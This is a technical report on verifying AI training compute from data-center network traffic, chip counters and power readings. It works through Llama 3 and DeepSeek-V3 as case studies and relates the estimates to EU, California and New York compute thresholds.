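No developer would want to hand its traffic to a rival government. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose the hashing design mentioned earlier in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The operator would keep the data, and the verifier would receive only hashes that reveal any later change. If the verifier asked about a particular hash, the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. The facility would repeat the declared computation and report whether the result matches, without showing the verifier the data.

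The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

Each side might suspect the other of tampering with the device, so Cankaya and colleagues split the light in the optical fibers instead of relying on a processor that both sides trust. The operator receives a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so it can check that only correct hashes leave the building. The verifier can check in the same way that the operator hasn't changed the hashes in transit. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them.

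The device is meant to stop an operator from getting a secretly trained model out of the data center unnoticed. It can't stop the training itself, because it sees only traffic at the edge of the data center. Even preventing smuggling is difficult. When a verifier repeats a computation on AI chips, tiny rounding differences can change the result, so it has to tolerate small mismatches, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips serving users at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They expect that software that gives exactly the same result every time would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have begun to release it.

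### The price of a record

Recording would give a verifier far more information than the other methods, but it would cost the most. Taps are best placed on the direct links between chips, where they could capture all the communication in a cluster. Baker and colleagues note that these links are often proprietary or part of the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to fit a tap. Taps farther away are easier to install but capture only part of the traffic. For precise results, a verifier might need a tap or sensor for every chip, which could mean making and installing millions of them.

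Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, published designs that each side can inspect, with some devices taken apart at random to look for hidden functions. The chips that repeat the computations need even more protection. The verifier would supply and run them, to be sure the results are genuine, in a room that the operator guards to make sure nothing else leaves it.

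The optical-splitter approach by Cankaya and colleagues reduces the need for this trust, but it exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. The researchers expect specialized hardware to reach full speed and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The operator would also have to store all the recorded data for as long as the verifier might ask about it.

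Access to the data is the hardest requirement for a cloud provider to accept. A tap is useful only if someone can read the traffic, so customers would have to leave it unencrypted or make the keys available later. The providers described at the start promise not to look at what their customers compute, so they could not install such a system without changing their contracts. Flow records and billing data don't require that change, but they don't contain enough information to answer most of the questions that could be answered from a recording.

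## Does traffic volume give the parameter count?

Dividing one replica's synchronization traffic by the bytes per parameter gives the right parameter count (N) only if every parameter's gradient crosses the network once per step and the provider knows the number format. Developers often make choices that break one of these conditions, usually to save memory or network capacity rather than to hide anything. Some of these choices make the estimate up to two or three times too high or too low, while others can put it off by a factor of several hundred.

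### Bytes per parameter

The calculation for Llama 3 gave 405 billion parameters because it used the correct value, 6 bytes per parameter. A provider would have to guess this value, which depends on both the number format and how the replicas share their work.

In a plain all-reduce, each gradient counts twice in the traffic, once in each phase. With a sharded optimizer, which splits the optimizer's working data across replicas, the second phase carries updated parameters instead. Full sharding saves more memory because each replica also stores only a slice of the parameters. Each replica collects the rest from the others before the forward pass, deletes them, and collects them again before the backward pass, which adds a second round of parameter traffic.

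The table shows what a provider would conclude from the same Llama traffic, 2.4 terabytes per replica in each step, under different assumptions.

| Assumed method | Bytes per gradient | Bytes per parameter sent | Total bytes per parameter | Estimated N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain all-reduce | 2 | None sent | 4 | 608 billion |
| Plain all-reduce | 4 | None sent | 8 | 304 billion |
| Sharded optimizer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 608 billion |
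| Sharded optimizer (Meta's method) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 405 billion |
| Full sharding | 2 | 2 | 6 | 405 billion |
| Full sharding | 4 | 2 | 8 | 304 billion |
| Full sharding | 4 | 4 | 12 | 203 billion |

The highest estimate is three times the lowest. A provider can also misidentify the method and still get the right parameter count, because full sharding at two bytes throughout totals 6 bytes per parameter, the same as Meta's method.

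Full sharding can cause a much larger error if the replicas collect the parameters again for every portion of the batch. With four-byte gradients and two-byte parameters, the total is then 4 + 2 × 2 × portions bytes per parameter, or 68 bytes for 16 portions. A provider that assumed 6 bytes would conclude that Llama had 4.6 trillion parameters.

Network speed limits how many bytes per parameter a training run can send. At 68 bytes per parameter, each chip in the Llama run would have to send 215 gigabytes per step, which would occupy its link for at least 4.3 of the 6.2 seconds. The link could carry at most about 98 bytes per parameter in a step of that length. Developers have good reason to stay far below that limit, because communication that doesn't overlap with computation leaves expensive chips idle.

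### Additions that the network doesn't carry

The ring formula assumes that the chips add up the gradients themselves, but some switches can do this instead. Each chip then sends its gradients to the switch once and receives the sums, so in a plain all-reduce it sends about half as many bytes as in a ring. A provider that didn't allow for this would underestimate N by a factor of about two.

With a sharded optimizer, the effect depends on whether the provider counts bytes sent or bytes received. Each chip still has to send all its gradients, but it receives the finished sums only for its own slice. If switches had done the adding in the Llama run and the chips had passed the updated parameters around a ring as before, the bytes sent would still give 405 billion parameters, but the bytes received would give about 137 billion. This mismatch would be a useful clue, because in an ordinary ring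 each chip sends as much as it receives.

A cloud provider should know whether its own switches add up gradients, but a verifier reading from an optical splitter might not. A switch that combines the gradients of 16 chips can pass on one sum instead of 16 sets, so a splitter between two switches would record far less traffic than one next to the chips. This kind of hardware may become more common. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI developer, has asked manufacturers for equipment that takes communication work off the main chips, and cites as an example Nvidia's SHARP technology, which adds gradients in switches.

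Chips can also add up gradients inside a server before sending anything over the network. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Bonato and colleagues traced ran on 16 chips in four servers, with a full replica on each chip. In a run like this, the four replicas in a server can combine their gradients over the fast internal links and exchange only the result with the other servers. The provider would see four servers synchronizing and might conclude that there were four replicas of four chips each.

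The provider's estimate of N would still be roughly right, because each server exchanges one model's worth of data, but its estimate of the number of replicas would be four times too low. If the developer had told the provider that there were 16 replicas, and the provider divided the visible traffic by 16, its estimate of N would be four times too low instead. The same errors can occur on a larger scale in racks that connect 72 chips with fast links, like those on which Bonato and colleagues traced xAI's Grok-1 model.

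### Sparse models and DeepSeek-V3

A mixture-of-experts model has groups of parameters, called experts, that each token can use or skip. A batch of millions of tokens uses practically all the experts, so the replicas have to synchronize gradients for all the parameters. But only the parameters that each token uses, called active parameters, add to the computation, so the formula 6 × N × tokens would give far too large a total even with a perfect estimate of N.

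DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the error can be. According to DeepSeek, the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and the main stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens. If the provider treated the model as dense, the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold. Using only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 250 billion FLOP per token including attention, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24.

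However, the dense reading is physically impossible. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Zhao and colleagues describe the H800 as similar to the H100 except for slower links between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic, which isn't needed for language models. Its 16-bit peak should therefore match the H100's 989 trillion FLOP per second. DeepSeek's final batch size was 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens. At its reported speed of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, a step took about 20 seconds.

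| | If all parameters were active | With the actual active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the formula | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Total compute | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Required speed per chip | 6,200 trillion FLOP per second | 340 trillion FLOP per second |
| Share of the 16-bit peak | 630 percent | 35 percent |
| Share of the 8-bit peak | 310 percent | 17 percent |

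DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit formats, but even at that precision a dense model would have needed three times the hardware's peak throughput. A provider that knew the batch size could therefore conclude that each token used only a fraction of the parameters.

But the provider doesn't normally know the batch size, and without it the provider would find no contradiction. If it assumed a dense model and 40 percent utilization of the 16-bit peak, it would calculate a batch of 4 million tokens, which is normal for a large model. Its batch size and number of active parameters would both be wrong, but the two errors would cancel. Its estimate of total compute from chip time would be 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the true value.

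The dense reading therefore becomes a problem when someone combines N from the traffic with a token count from another source, such as the developer's declaration. The token count also lets the regulator catch the mistake, by comparing the resulting compute estimate with the chip-hours. All of DeepSeek-V3's training, including the later stages, took 2.79 million chip-hours. Even at the theoretical peak, that is just too few to reach the EU threshold with 16-bit arithmetic, and with 8-bit arithmetic it allows at most 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of what the dense reading requires.

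### Expert traffic

Sending tokens to their experts and back also creates network traffic. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to as many as four servers in each of 58 layers. Sending the token's data to each server takes about 7,000 bytes, and returning the result takes twice as many. With a similar amount for the backward pass, the total is up to 10 megabytes per token, or 630 terabytes per step for the whole cluster.

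By comparison, exchanging 671 billion parameters once at 6 bytes each takes only 4 terabytes. If a provider mistook even 1 percent of the expert traffic for gradient synchronization, it would add more than 4 terabytes to its synchronization estimate and badly overestimate N.

Existing software might mistake expert transfers for gradient synchronization. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a Huawei Cloud system that labels connections with equal-sized transfers as pipeline traffic and all others as gradient synchronization. Expert transfers vary in size with the number of tokens each expert receives, so this rule would probably mislabel them. A system meant for sparse models would need a third label for expert transfers.

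Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that gradient traffic can be separated from expert traffic. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 760 million parameters on eight chips and published how much data each chip sent to every other. At step 10, for example, one chip sent 3.60 gigabytes to its neighbor in the ring and received 2.66 gigabytes back. Expert traffic should be about equal in both directions, because tokens travel out and return, whereas the ring sends gradients in only one direction. The difference of 0.94 gigabytes is therefore an estimate of the gradient traffic.

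The same subtraction gives 0.94 gigabytes for all eight pairs of neighbors at step 10. By step 90, the expert traffic had grown by almost a fifth because more tokens were using two experts instead of one, but the difference was still 0.93 or 0.94 gigabytes for every pair. Li and colleagues didn't do this calculation, and eight chips are a very small cluster. Still, the result shows that subtraction can recover a steady synchronization signal from much larger traffic that changes from step to step.

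That signal leaves out the experts. Li and colleagues spread them over all eight chips, so each expert had only one copy and needed no synchronization. Only the other layers, which every chip held in full, produced gradient traffic. At two bytes per gradient, 0.94 gigabytes corresponds to about 270 million parameters, a little over a third of the model.

DeepSeek's layout avoids this extreme but comes fairly close. Each of its 16 pipeline groups has 128 chips, and the experts in a layer are spread over 64 of them. That leaves two copies of each expert, or four counting the extra copy that DeepSeek's pipeline method keeps. The ring formula's factor of (d − 1)/d, which is close to 1 with 128 replicas, is then one half or three quarters. A provider that assumed many replicas would underestimate the experts' parameters by 25 to 50 percent. Layers outside the experts exist in many more copies,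 so the provider would have to count copies separately for each part of the model.

The provider can tell from expert traffic that a model is sparse, but can't reliably estimate how many parameters are active. When several of a token's experts are in the same server, DeepSeek's software sends the token over the network once and makes the remaining copies over the fast links inside the server. Zhao and colleagues explain that the traffic therefore depends on how many servers a token visits, not how many experts it uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of these experts per token, and DeepSeek estimates that it could use up to 13 with the same communication overhead. Based on the published layer dimensions, that would raise the active parameters from 37 billion to about 50 billion and the computation per token by about a third, with no corresponding change in network traffic.

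### Training only part of a model

Developers who adapt an existing model often leave most of its parameters unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to do this, freezes the original parameters and adds a pair of much smaller matrices alongside each large one. Only the small matrices have gradients to synchronize.

A 16,384 × 16,384 matrix has 268 million parameters. A typical LoRA pair might consist of a 16,384 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 16,384 matrix, which together have about 524,000 parameters, or 1/512 as many. If a developer used the same ratio throughout a 405-billion-parameter model, the replicas would synchronize gradients for only about 800 million parameters, and the provider would estimate N to be about 800 million.

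Freezing parameters reduces computation much less than it reduces traffic. The chips still run every token forward and backward through the whole model, and skip only the gradient calculations for the frozen parameters. This reduces the work from about six operations per parameter per token to four. If training compute were estimated from the parameter count implied by traffic and a known number of tokens, the result would be about 340 times too low.

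In this example, the provider could tell from the layout that the developer was using LoRA. A developer would have no reason to split an 800-million-parameter model over 128 chips, since its parameters take up only 1.6 gigabytes and a single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The pipeline traffic between servers would also be far larger than such a small model could produce. But if the original model were smaller, with 8 billion parameters for example, each replica could fit inside a single server. The provider would then see only the small exchanges of LoRA gradients, and the run would look like the full training of a very small model.

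People use LoRA for ordinary fine-tuning, so this problem arises even without any intent to evade. A provider can't ignore these runs, because fine-tuning counts toward California's threshold.

### Synchronizing less often

A developer can also update all the parameters but synchronize them less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each replica trains on its own for many steps. The replicas then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange and continue from the result. This lets developers train over slow connections, including between data centers.

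In a test run, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model across two servers with DiLoCo, synchronizing once every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers was about 100 gigabytes, compared with more than 10 terabytes when they trained the same model with full sharding and an exchange in every step. The DiLoCo traffic came in occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second separated by long silences, while the fully sharded run produced a continuous stream of about 2 gigabytes per second.

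DiLoCo reduced traffic about a hundredfold, although exchanging data 500 times less often might be expected to reduce it at least five hundredfold. The published results don't give the number of steps in either run, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from differences in run length. The figures are therefore better evidence that DiLoCo greatly reduces traffic than of an exact ratio.

DiLoCo need not affect the estimate of N at all. Each exchange still covers every parameter, so the provider can divide the bytes in one burst by the bytes per parameter as before. (It would get a much lower figure if it averaged the traffic over time and assumed a typical step length.) What goes wrong is the number of steps. If Meta had trained Llama this way and each step had still taken 6.2 seconds, the provider would have seen a burst about every 52 minutes:

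| | Actual run | Provider's estimate if it takes each burst for a step |
|---|---|---|
| Step period | 6.2 seconds | 52 minutes |
| Number of steps | 930,000 | 1,860 |
| Batch size, calculated from chip speed | 16.8 million tokens | 8.4 billion tokens |
| Total compute from chip time | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The compute total estimated from chip time stays the same because the step period cancels out. But an estimate that combines the counted steps with a normal batch size could be too low. With 1,860 steps of 16.8 million tokens each, it would be only 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below any legal threshold.

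A batch of 8.4 billion tokens is so far outside normal practice that the provider should suspect infrequent synchronization. In the Llama layout, the provider could check this from the pipeline traffic. Each replica occupies 16 servers, which would keep exchanging intermediate results between the bursts, and the pipeline would normally empty and refill at every step. Counting these cycles should give the real number of steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's replicas each fit inside one server, so there was no such traffic to count.

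### Which errors the provider can resolve

The number of bytes per parameter is normally one of a few values, so the provider only has to choose between candidate parameter counts, such as 608, 405, 304 and 203 billion. The relative sizes of the separate exchanges can help. In the Llama run, the reduce-scatter is twice as large as the all-gather, which would suggest four bytes per gradient and two per parameter, and therefore 405 billion parameters.

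Full sharding requires three exchanges per layer in each step instead of two. If the replicas collect the parameters again for every portion of the batch, the same exchanges recur many times within a step, and the provider can count the repetitions.

The case is harder when the two phases are the same size, because both could use two bytes per value or both could use four. The shapes of the layers might then show which is right. Bonato and colleagues found that the 202 exchanges in one step of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model came in only 15 distinct kinds, 12 of which carried nearly all the data. Their sizes follow from the dimensions of the model's matrices. For example, if a 268-megabyte exchange carries the gradients of a square matrix, four bytes per gradient would mean 8,192 rows and columns, which is a common size. Two bytes would mean 11,585, which a developer is very unlikely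 to choose because chips work most efficiently with dimensions that are multiples of 64 or 128.

This argument rests on arithmetic and has not been tested as a method. It also requires identifying individual matrices, which can be hard because tensor parallelism splits them and software may bundle several layers together. Li and colleagues saw such bundling in PyTorch, which combined the gradients of small layers into messages of about 25 megabytes.

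Noise in the records is a smaller concern. Jiang and colleagues mention lost packets, repeated transmissions and missing flow records. These might change a byte count by a few percent, but the candidates for N differ by at least a third. A provider can also average over thousands of steps.

Frozen parameters and experts that exist in only one copy add nothing to the synchronization traffic, and there can be almost any number of them, so the provider can't determine that number in the same way. The byte count then gives only a minimum for the model's size. The layout may show that the model must be larger, as in the LoRA example, but not by how much.

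Synchronization traffic also doesn't show what share of the parameters is active. If a developer declared 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, the traffic would match whether the true active count was 37 billion or 50 billion.

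## Can batch size and utilization be measured independently?

A provider that knows the exact parameter count still needs the batch size (B), the number of tokens processed in each step, to check total compute. If it calculates B from an assumed utilization (U), the parameter count cancels out and the total is the same as the estimate from chip-hours. The provider therefore has to measure B or U independently of the other. Pipeline traffic can provide B in some runs, and readings from the chips give some evidence of U.

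### Counting tokens in pipeline traffic

Pipeline transfers consist of activation vectors, each a list of numbers representing one token at that point in the model. Each list's length is the model's width (h), and a list of the same length comes back in the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives the transfer volume for each portion of a batch as its number of tokens times the width. Avesani and colleagues show that cutting the batch into smaller portions changes the timing of the transfers but not their total size.

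Both papers start from a known batch size. No published study appears to run the calculation backward, so the derivation below is untested. For two neighboring servers in a pipeline:

bytes each way per step = crossings × (B ÷ replicas) × h × bytes per value

Crossings are the number of times each token passes between the two servers in the forward pass. The provider solves for the batch size:

B = replicas × bytes each way per step ÷ (crossings × h × bytes per value)

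In the main stage of Llama 3's training, each replica processed 131,072 tokens per step. The model's width is 16,384, so at two bytes per value, each token's vector takes 32,768 bytes. Each crossing therefore transfers 4.3 gigabytes each way.

The real traffic was probably eight times larger. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta gave each server several separate pieces of the model, called stages, instead of one continuous group of layers. This method, called interleaving, reduces the time servers spend waiting for work but sends every token around the 16 servers several times. Meta put one layer in each stage, which makes about eight stages per server and therefore eight crossings, or 34 gigabytes each way. The reported idle time supports this count. In theory, the ratio of idle to computing time is 15 ÷ (16 portions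 × 8 stages), or 11.7 percent, and the paper reports 12 percent.

From 34 gigabytes and eight crossings, the provider would calculate a batch of 16.8 million tokens. With 405 billion parameters and a step period of 6.2 seconds, the chips must then be running at about 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. The provider didn't have to assume a utilization to get this result. (The agreement with Meta's own figure is not a test of the method, because the 6.2 seconds came from Meta's published speed.)

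### Finding the width and the number of crossings

The provider can estimate both the width and the number of crossings, though it sees neither directly. A dense language model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, which gives 406 billion for the 126-layer Llama 3 model. Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the width is 128, 102 and 130 times the number of layers for the smallest, middle and largest models. If the provider assumes a fixed ratio, the parameter count grows with the cube of the width, so overestimating the parameter count by 50 percent makes the width estimate only about 15 percent too high.

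The size of individual transfers can narrow the estimate of the width further. If each portion is one text of 8,192 tokens, a server passes it on in transfers that total 268 megabytes, so tokens times width is about 134 million. Developers usually train on texts whose length is a power of two, in which case the width must be about 8,192, 16,384 or 32,768. The provider can then choose the value closest to its rough estimate.

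The table applies this to the four parameter counts from the previous section that the provider couldn't distinguish using synchronization traffic. It assumes the width is 130 times the number of layers.

| Assumed N | Rough width | Width that fits the transfers | Layers implied | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 608 billion | 18,700 | 16,384 | 189 | 60 percent |
| 405 billion | 16,400 | 16,384 | 126 | 40 percent |
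| 304 billion | 14,900 | 16,384 | 94 | 30 percent |
| 203 billion | 13,000 | 16,384 | 63 | 20 percent |

All four lead to the same width, so the provider gets the right batch size even if it chooses the wrong parameter count. Its total for compute would still be wrong, because compute depends on N as well as B. None of the four utilizations is implausible enough to rule out.

The number of layers helps the provider narrow down the parameter count. Sixteen servers with eight stages each make 128 stages. Models with 94 or 63 layers have too few to fill them, and a model with 189 layers would fill them unevenly, which leaves 405 billion parameters. The provider couldn't rule out the other values this way if the stages were fewer and larger.

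The provider can count the crossings by comparing the pipeline traffic from the last server to the first with the traffic between other neighbors. Each token goes around the ring of servers eight times but stops at the last server on its final trip, so it passes from the last server back to the first only seven times. That link carries seven-eighths as much pipeline traffic as the others, which implies eight crossings. With two crossings it would carry half as much, and without interleaving it would carry none.

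A provider that overlooked the interleaving and assumed one crossing would estimate a batch of 134 million tokens. For that estimate to be right, the chips would have to run at 320 percent of their 16-bit peak, or 160 percent of their 8-bit peak, so the provider would know it had made a mistake.

Changes in batch size are easier to detect than the batch size itself, because the width and the number of crossings normally stay the same. When Meta doubled the batch during training, the pipeline traffic per step would have doubled too. A provider could also have used pipeline traffic to explain the 7 percent saving in chip time in the earlier comparison between the layouts with 8,192 and 16,384 chips. With half as many replicas, each replica processed twice as many tokens and would have produced twice as much pipeline traffic. The total batch was therefore the same size, and the saving came from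 greater efficiency.

### Runs where the method fails

Interleaving varies even between runs of the same model. Nvidia's published settings for training Llama 3.1 405B divide the model into eight pipeline groups with two stages each, while Meta used 16 groups with eight stages each. Nvidia's settings for the 70-billion-parameter version use four groups with five stages each. *Compass-v3* (2025), a report on a language model for online shopping, describes interleaved stages with different numbers of layers. A provider therefore has to measure the number of crossings in each run.

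Tensor parallelism adds another uncertainty. The formula from Narayanan and colleagues gives the volume between two chips, but each server in the Llama run had eight. Each of the eight can send the vectors for a different eighth of the tokens or for all of them. Chu and colleagues' account of the exchanges inside each server suggests that Meta's chips each sent an eighth, and the 34-gigabyte figure above is based on that. If each chip had sent all the vectors, the traffic would have been eight times as large.

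Some runs have no pipeline. Meta considered using only full sharding and tensor parallelism, but Chu and colleagues explain that sending parameters would have taken too long. Each parameter takes two bytes to send and is used in two operations per token in the forward pass. With 8,192 tokens, that is 8,192 operations per byte, but an H100 could perform about 20,000 in the time its network link takes to send one byte, so the chip would have to wait for the network. The result differs for smaller models, larger batches and faster links. In racks that connect 72 chips directly, the pipeline might also run entirely inside a rack, where the provider could not see it.

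When Meta trained on very long texts, it split each text of 131,072 tokens among chips in 16 servers, which had to exchange data about the text in every layer. According to Chu and colleagues, this traffic was similar in volume to the pipeline's, so the provider would have to separate the two.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count is a poor guide to the width. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, but its 671 billion parameters would suggest about 19,400 if the model were dense. Transfer sizes would narrow the choice to 7,168, 14,336 or 28,672, and the provider would pick 14,336, the closest to 19,400, and estimate the batch at half its true size. Expert traffic also grows with the number of tokens, but to calculate B from it the provider would need to know the width, the number of layers and how the model distributes tokens among experts.

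### Utilization in published runs

If the provider can't measure the batch size B, it has to assume a value for the utilization U. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical range for large runs. When utilization is the only unknown, Epoch counts the estimate among its more reliable ones, which it expects to be within a factor of three of the true value 90 percent of the time.

Several reports from 2026 give figures below that range. *Beam Model Technical Report* covers a mixture-of-experts model. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* describes a model that recommends advertisements, and *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* includes a model that generates images and video. The table compares these models with Llama 3.

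| Model | Chips | Utilization | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 or 16,384 H100s | 38 to 43 percent | Three training configurations |
| Image and video model, 8 billion parameters | 256 GB200s | 26 percent | The developers' own figure |
| GEM | Several thousand recent chips | 20 to 25 percent | After Meta had doubled its efficiency |
| Beam | B300s | 21 percent | Steady running in the main stage of training |
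| Beam | B300s | 18 percent | All steps in that stage, including slow ones after restarts |

Only Llama 3 and Beam are close to the case that matters here, and two models are too few to show a trend. They do show that a utilization percentage typical of one chip can be wrong for another. The B300's 16-bit peak is 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, more than twice the H100's. At 21 percent utilization, each of Beam's chips performed about 470 trillion operations per second, compared with 400 trillion in the main Llama run. A provider that assumed 40 percent utilization for Beam would overestimate its average speed by a factor of 2.2.

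Published utilization percentages also depend on which operations the developers count. Beam's figure leaves out attention, which accounts for about 2 percent of Beam's operations. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes attention, which makes up 22 percent of all operations in its formula for an 8-billion-parameter model. A provider that takes a utilization from one report and a formula from another could make an error of that size without noticing.

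Synchronization traffic reveals one part of utilization, the time chips lose to communication. Avesani and colleagues trained a small language model on one to seven chips, with about the same number of tokens per chip each time. The step period rose from 0.93 seconds on one chip to 1.39 seconds on seven. Packet recordings showed that synchronization took 0.34 seconds of the longer step, which accounts for all but 0.12 seconds of the increase. The recordings couldn't show how close to its peak speed the single chip had been running.

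### The number format

For an H100 in an unknown number format, the true speed could be from 30 percent of the 16-bit peak to 50 percent of the 8-bit peak, a more than threefold range. Uncertainty about utilization contributes a factor of 1.7, and uncertainty about the format contributes a factor of two.

8-bit training may gain much less than a factor of two in practice. DeepSeek-V3's chips reached only 17 percent of their 8-bit peak, by the previous section's calculation. A provider that knew about the 8-bit arithmetic and assumed 40 percent of that peak would have estimated more than twice the true total.

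Newer chips widen the range because they can also train with 4-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures the speed of 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak and notes that the result can exceed 100 percent. The effect of an unknown format may therefore now exceed a factor of two.

Pipeline traffic avoids part of this problem, since 6 × N × B × steps doesn't include the chip's peak speed. But the estimate also depends on how many bytes the chips send per activation value. If they send one and the provider assumes two, it will estimate half the true batch size and half the total compute. The provider can't be sure of this number from the format used for arithmetic, because software can convert the values before sending them. DeepSeek-V3 sent tokens to its experts at one byte per value and returned the results at two.

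### Reading utilization from the chip

Nvidia's chips have counters that record how busy their arithmetic circuits are. For the image and video model in the table, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* calculated a utilization of 34 percent from these counters, compared with the developers' figure of 26 percent. The chips were repeating the forward pass to save memory, and including those repeated operations raised the developers' figure to 33 percent.

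This is good evidence that the counters are accurate. However, they include the repeated operations, so a provider using them would overestimate this run's training compute by about 30 percent.

The provider also has to trust the readings, but on a bare-metal server the customer controls the software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that whoever controls the server's software can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no secure log of its use.

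Monfared and colleagues instead propose sending the chip small tasks, such as multiplying two matrices, and timing how long it takes to return the results. A chip that is already busy takes longer. The delay indicates whether the chip is in use, but not how many operations it is performing. The tasks themselves use time and power, and the customer would have to let them run.

### Estimating FLOP from power

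Power consumption is another possible measure. A researcher tested this in July 2026 on a Jetson Orin Nano, an inexpensive single-board Nvidia computer that uses at most 25 watts. The estimator reads two signals, the power drawn by the processors and how often the memory controller is active. It subtracts the energy used for other purposes and converts the rest into operations:

FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − other overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

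The researcher set the constants by running training jobs with known operation counts. Of 26 artificial jobs, the researcher kept the 21 that had the graphics processor active at least 80 percent of the time. Each test used 14 of these jobs to calibrate the estimator and the other seven to check it, with 200 different random splits.

The average error was 4.5 percent, much smaller than the uncertainty from assuming a utilization, and overestimates and underestimates nearly balanced out. However, in 59 percent of the splits, at least one of the seven test jobs had an error above 10 percent. That is about the share we would expect if two of the 21 jobs were consistently hard to estimate. Such errors would not average out in a large cluster, because its thousands of chips all run the same job.

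The result doesn't yet apply to data centers, partly because the test jobs ran on the same computer and in the same session as the jobs used to calibrate the constants. A verifier would have to run known jobs on the developer's chips, or show that constants measured on one chip are valid for another.

Chips in a cluster also spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and they use power while they wait. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) studies the relationship between power and utilization only for training limited by arithmetic speed, on the grounds that a simple relationship is unlikely when memory is the bottleneck. The Jetson test had no network, and the researcher removed the jobs with the most idle time.

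All the jobs used 32-bit arithmetic, but large models usually train in 16 bits or fewer. Lower-precision operations take less energy, so an estimator calibrated on 32-bit jobs would undercount them. The verifier would need separate constants for each format and a way to find out which format the customer was using.

Nobody tried to fool the estimator either. It relied on the computer's own power sensor, whose readings a customer who controls the software could falsify. A probe around the power cable would be harder to tamper with, but the existing experiments with such probes on data-center chips classify the work instead of counting operations. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) classifies workloads using 23 hours of recordings from an H200.

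The researcher plans to repeat the test on a server with two V100s (older data-center chips) and to add the size of the transfers between them as an input.

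## From one job's estimate to a legal threshold

Suppose a cloud provider has solved the problems in the last two sections and knows that one job on its chips took exactly 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It still can't tell whether the developer has duties under EU law, because the legal threshold applies to all the computation that went into a model, and a job is only what one customer ran on one set of chips. The same model may also have used computation from earlier jobs, other data centers, or chips that only generated text, and some of the 8 × 10^24 FLOP may not count toward the threshold.

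### What the rules count

The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. One of its recitals (explanatory notes) gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In its guidelines, the European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's introductory web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

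The guidelines also list computation that developers can leave out. The table compares these rules with what a provider would see on its network.

| Activity | Counts toward the EU threshold? | Produces gradient synchronization? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples | No |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
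| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes | Yes, in separate jobs |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No | Yes |
| Training a reward model, which scores the new model's answers | No | Yes |
| Research that helps only through what the staff learn from it | No | Usually |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | No | No |

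The last two columns often differ, so a provider that added up all synchronized work would include some computation that doesn't count toward the legal threshold and miss some that does.

Experts also disagree about which compute should count. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could store and reuse for other models, since this is more like preparing a dataset than training. They would include the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training. They acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data without making this distinction, so a developer that followed their advice could report a lower total than the Commission expects.

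California's SB 53 has a shorter definition. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It includes both integer and floating-point operations, and it does not mention synthetic data.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by also covering models distilled from a very large one (trained on its outputs) if the smaller model's computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53. Under a rule like the original, a provider would have to know which model supplied the outputs, and traffic between training chips doesn't show that.

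### Where the model came from

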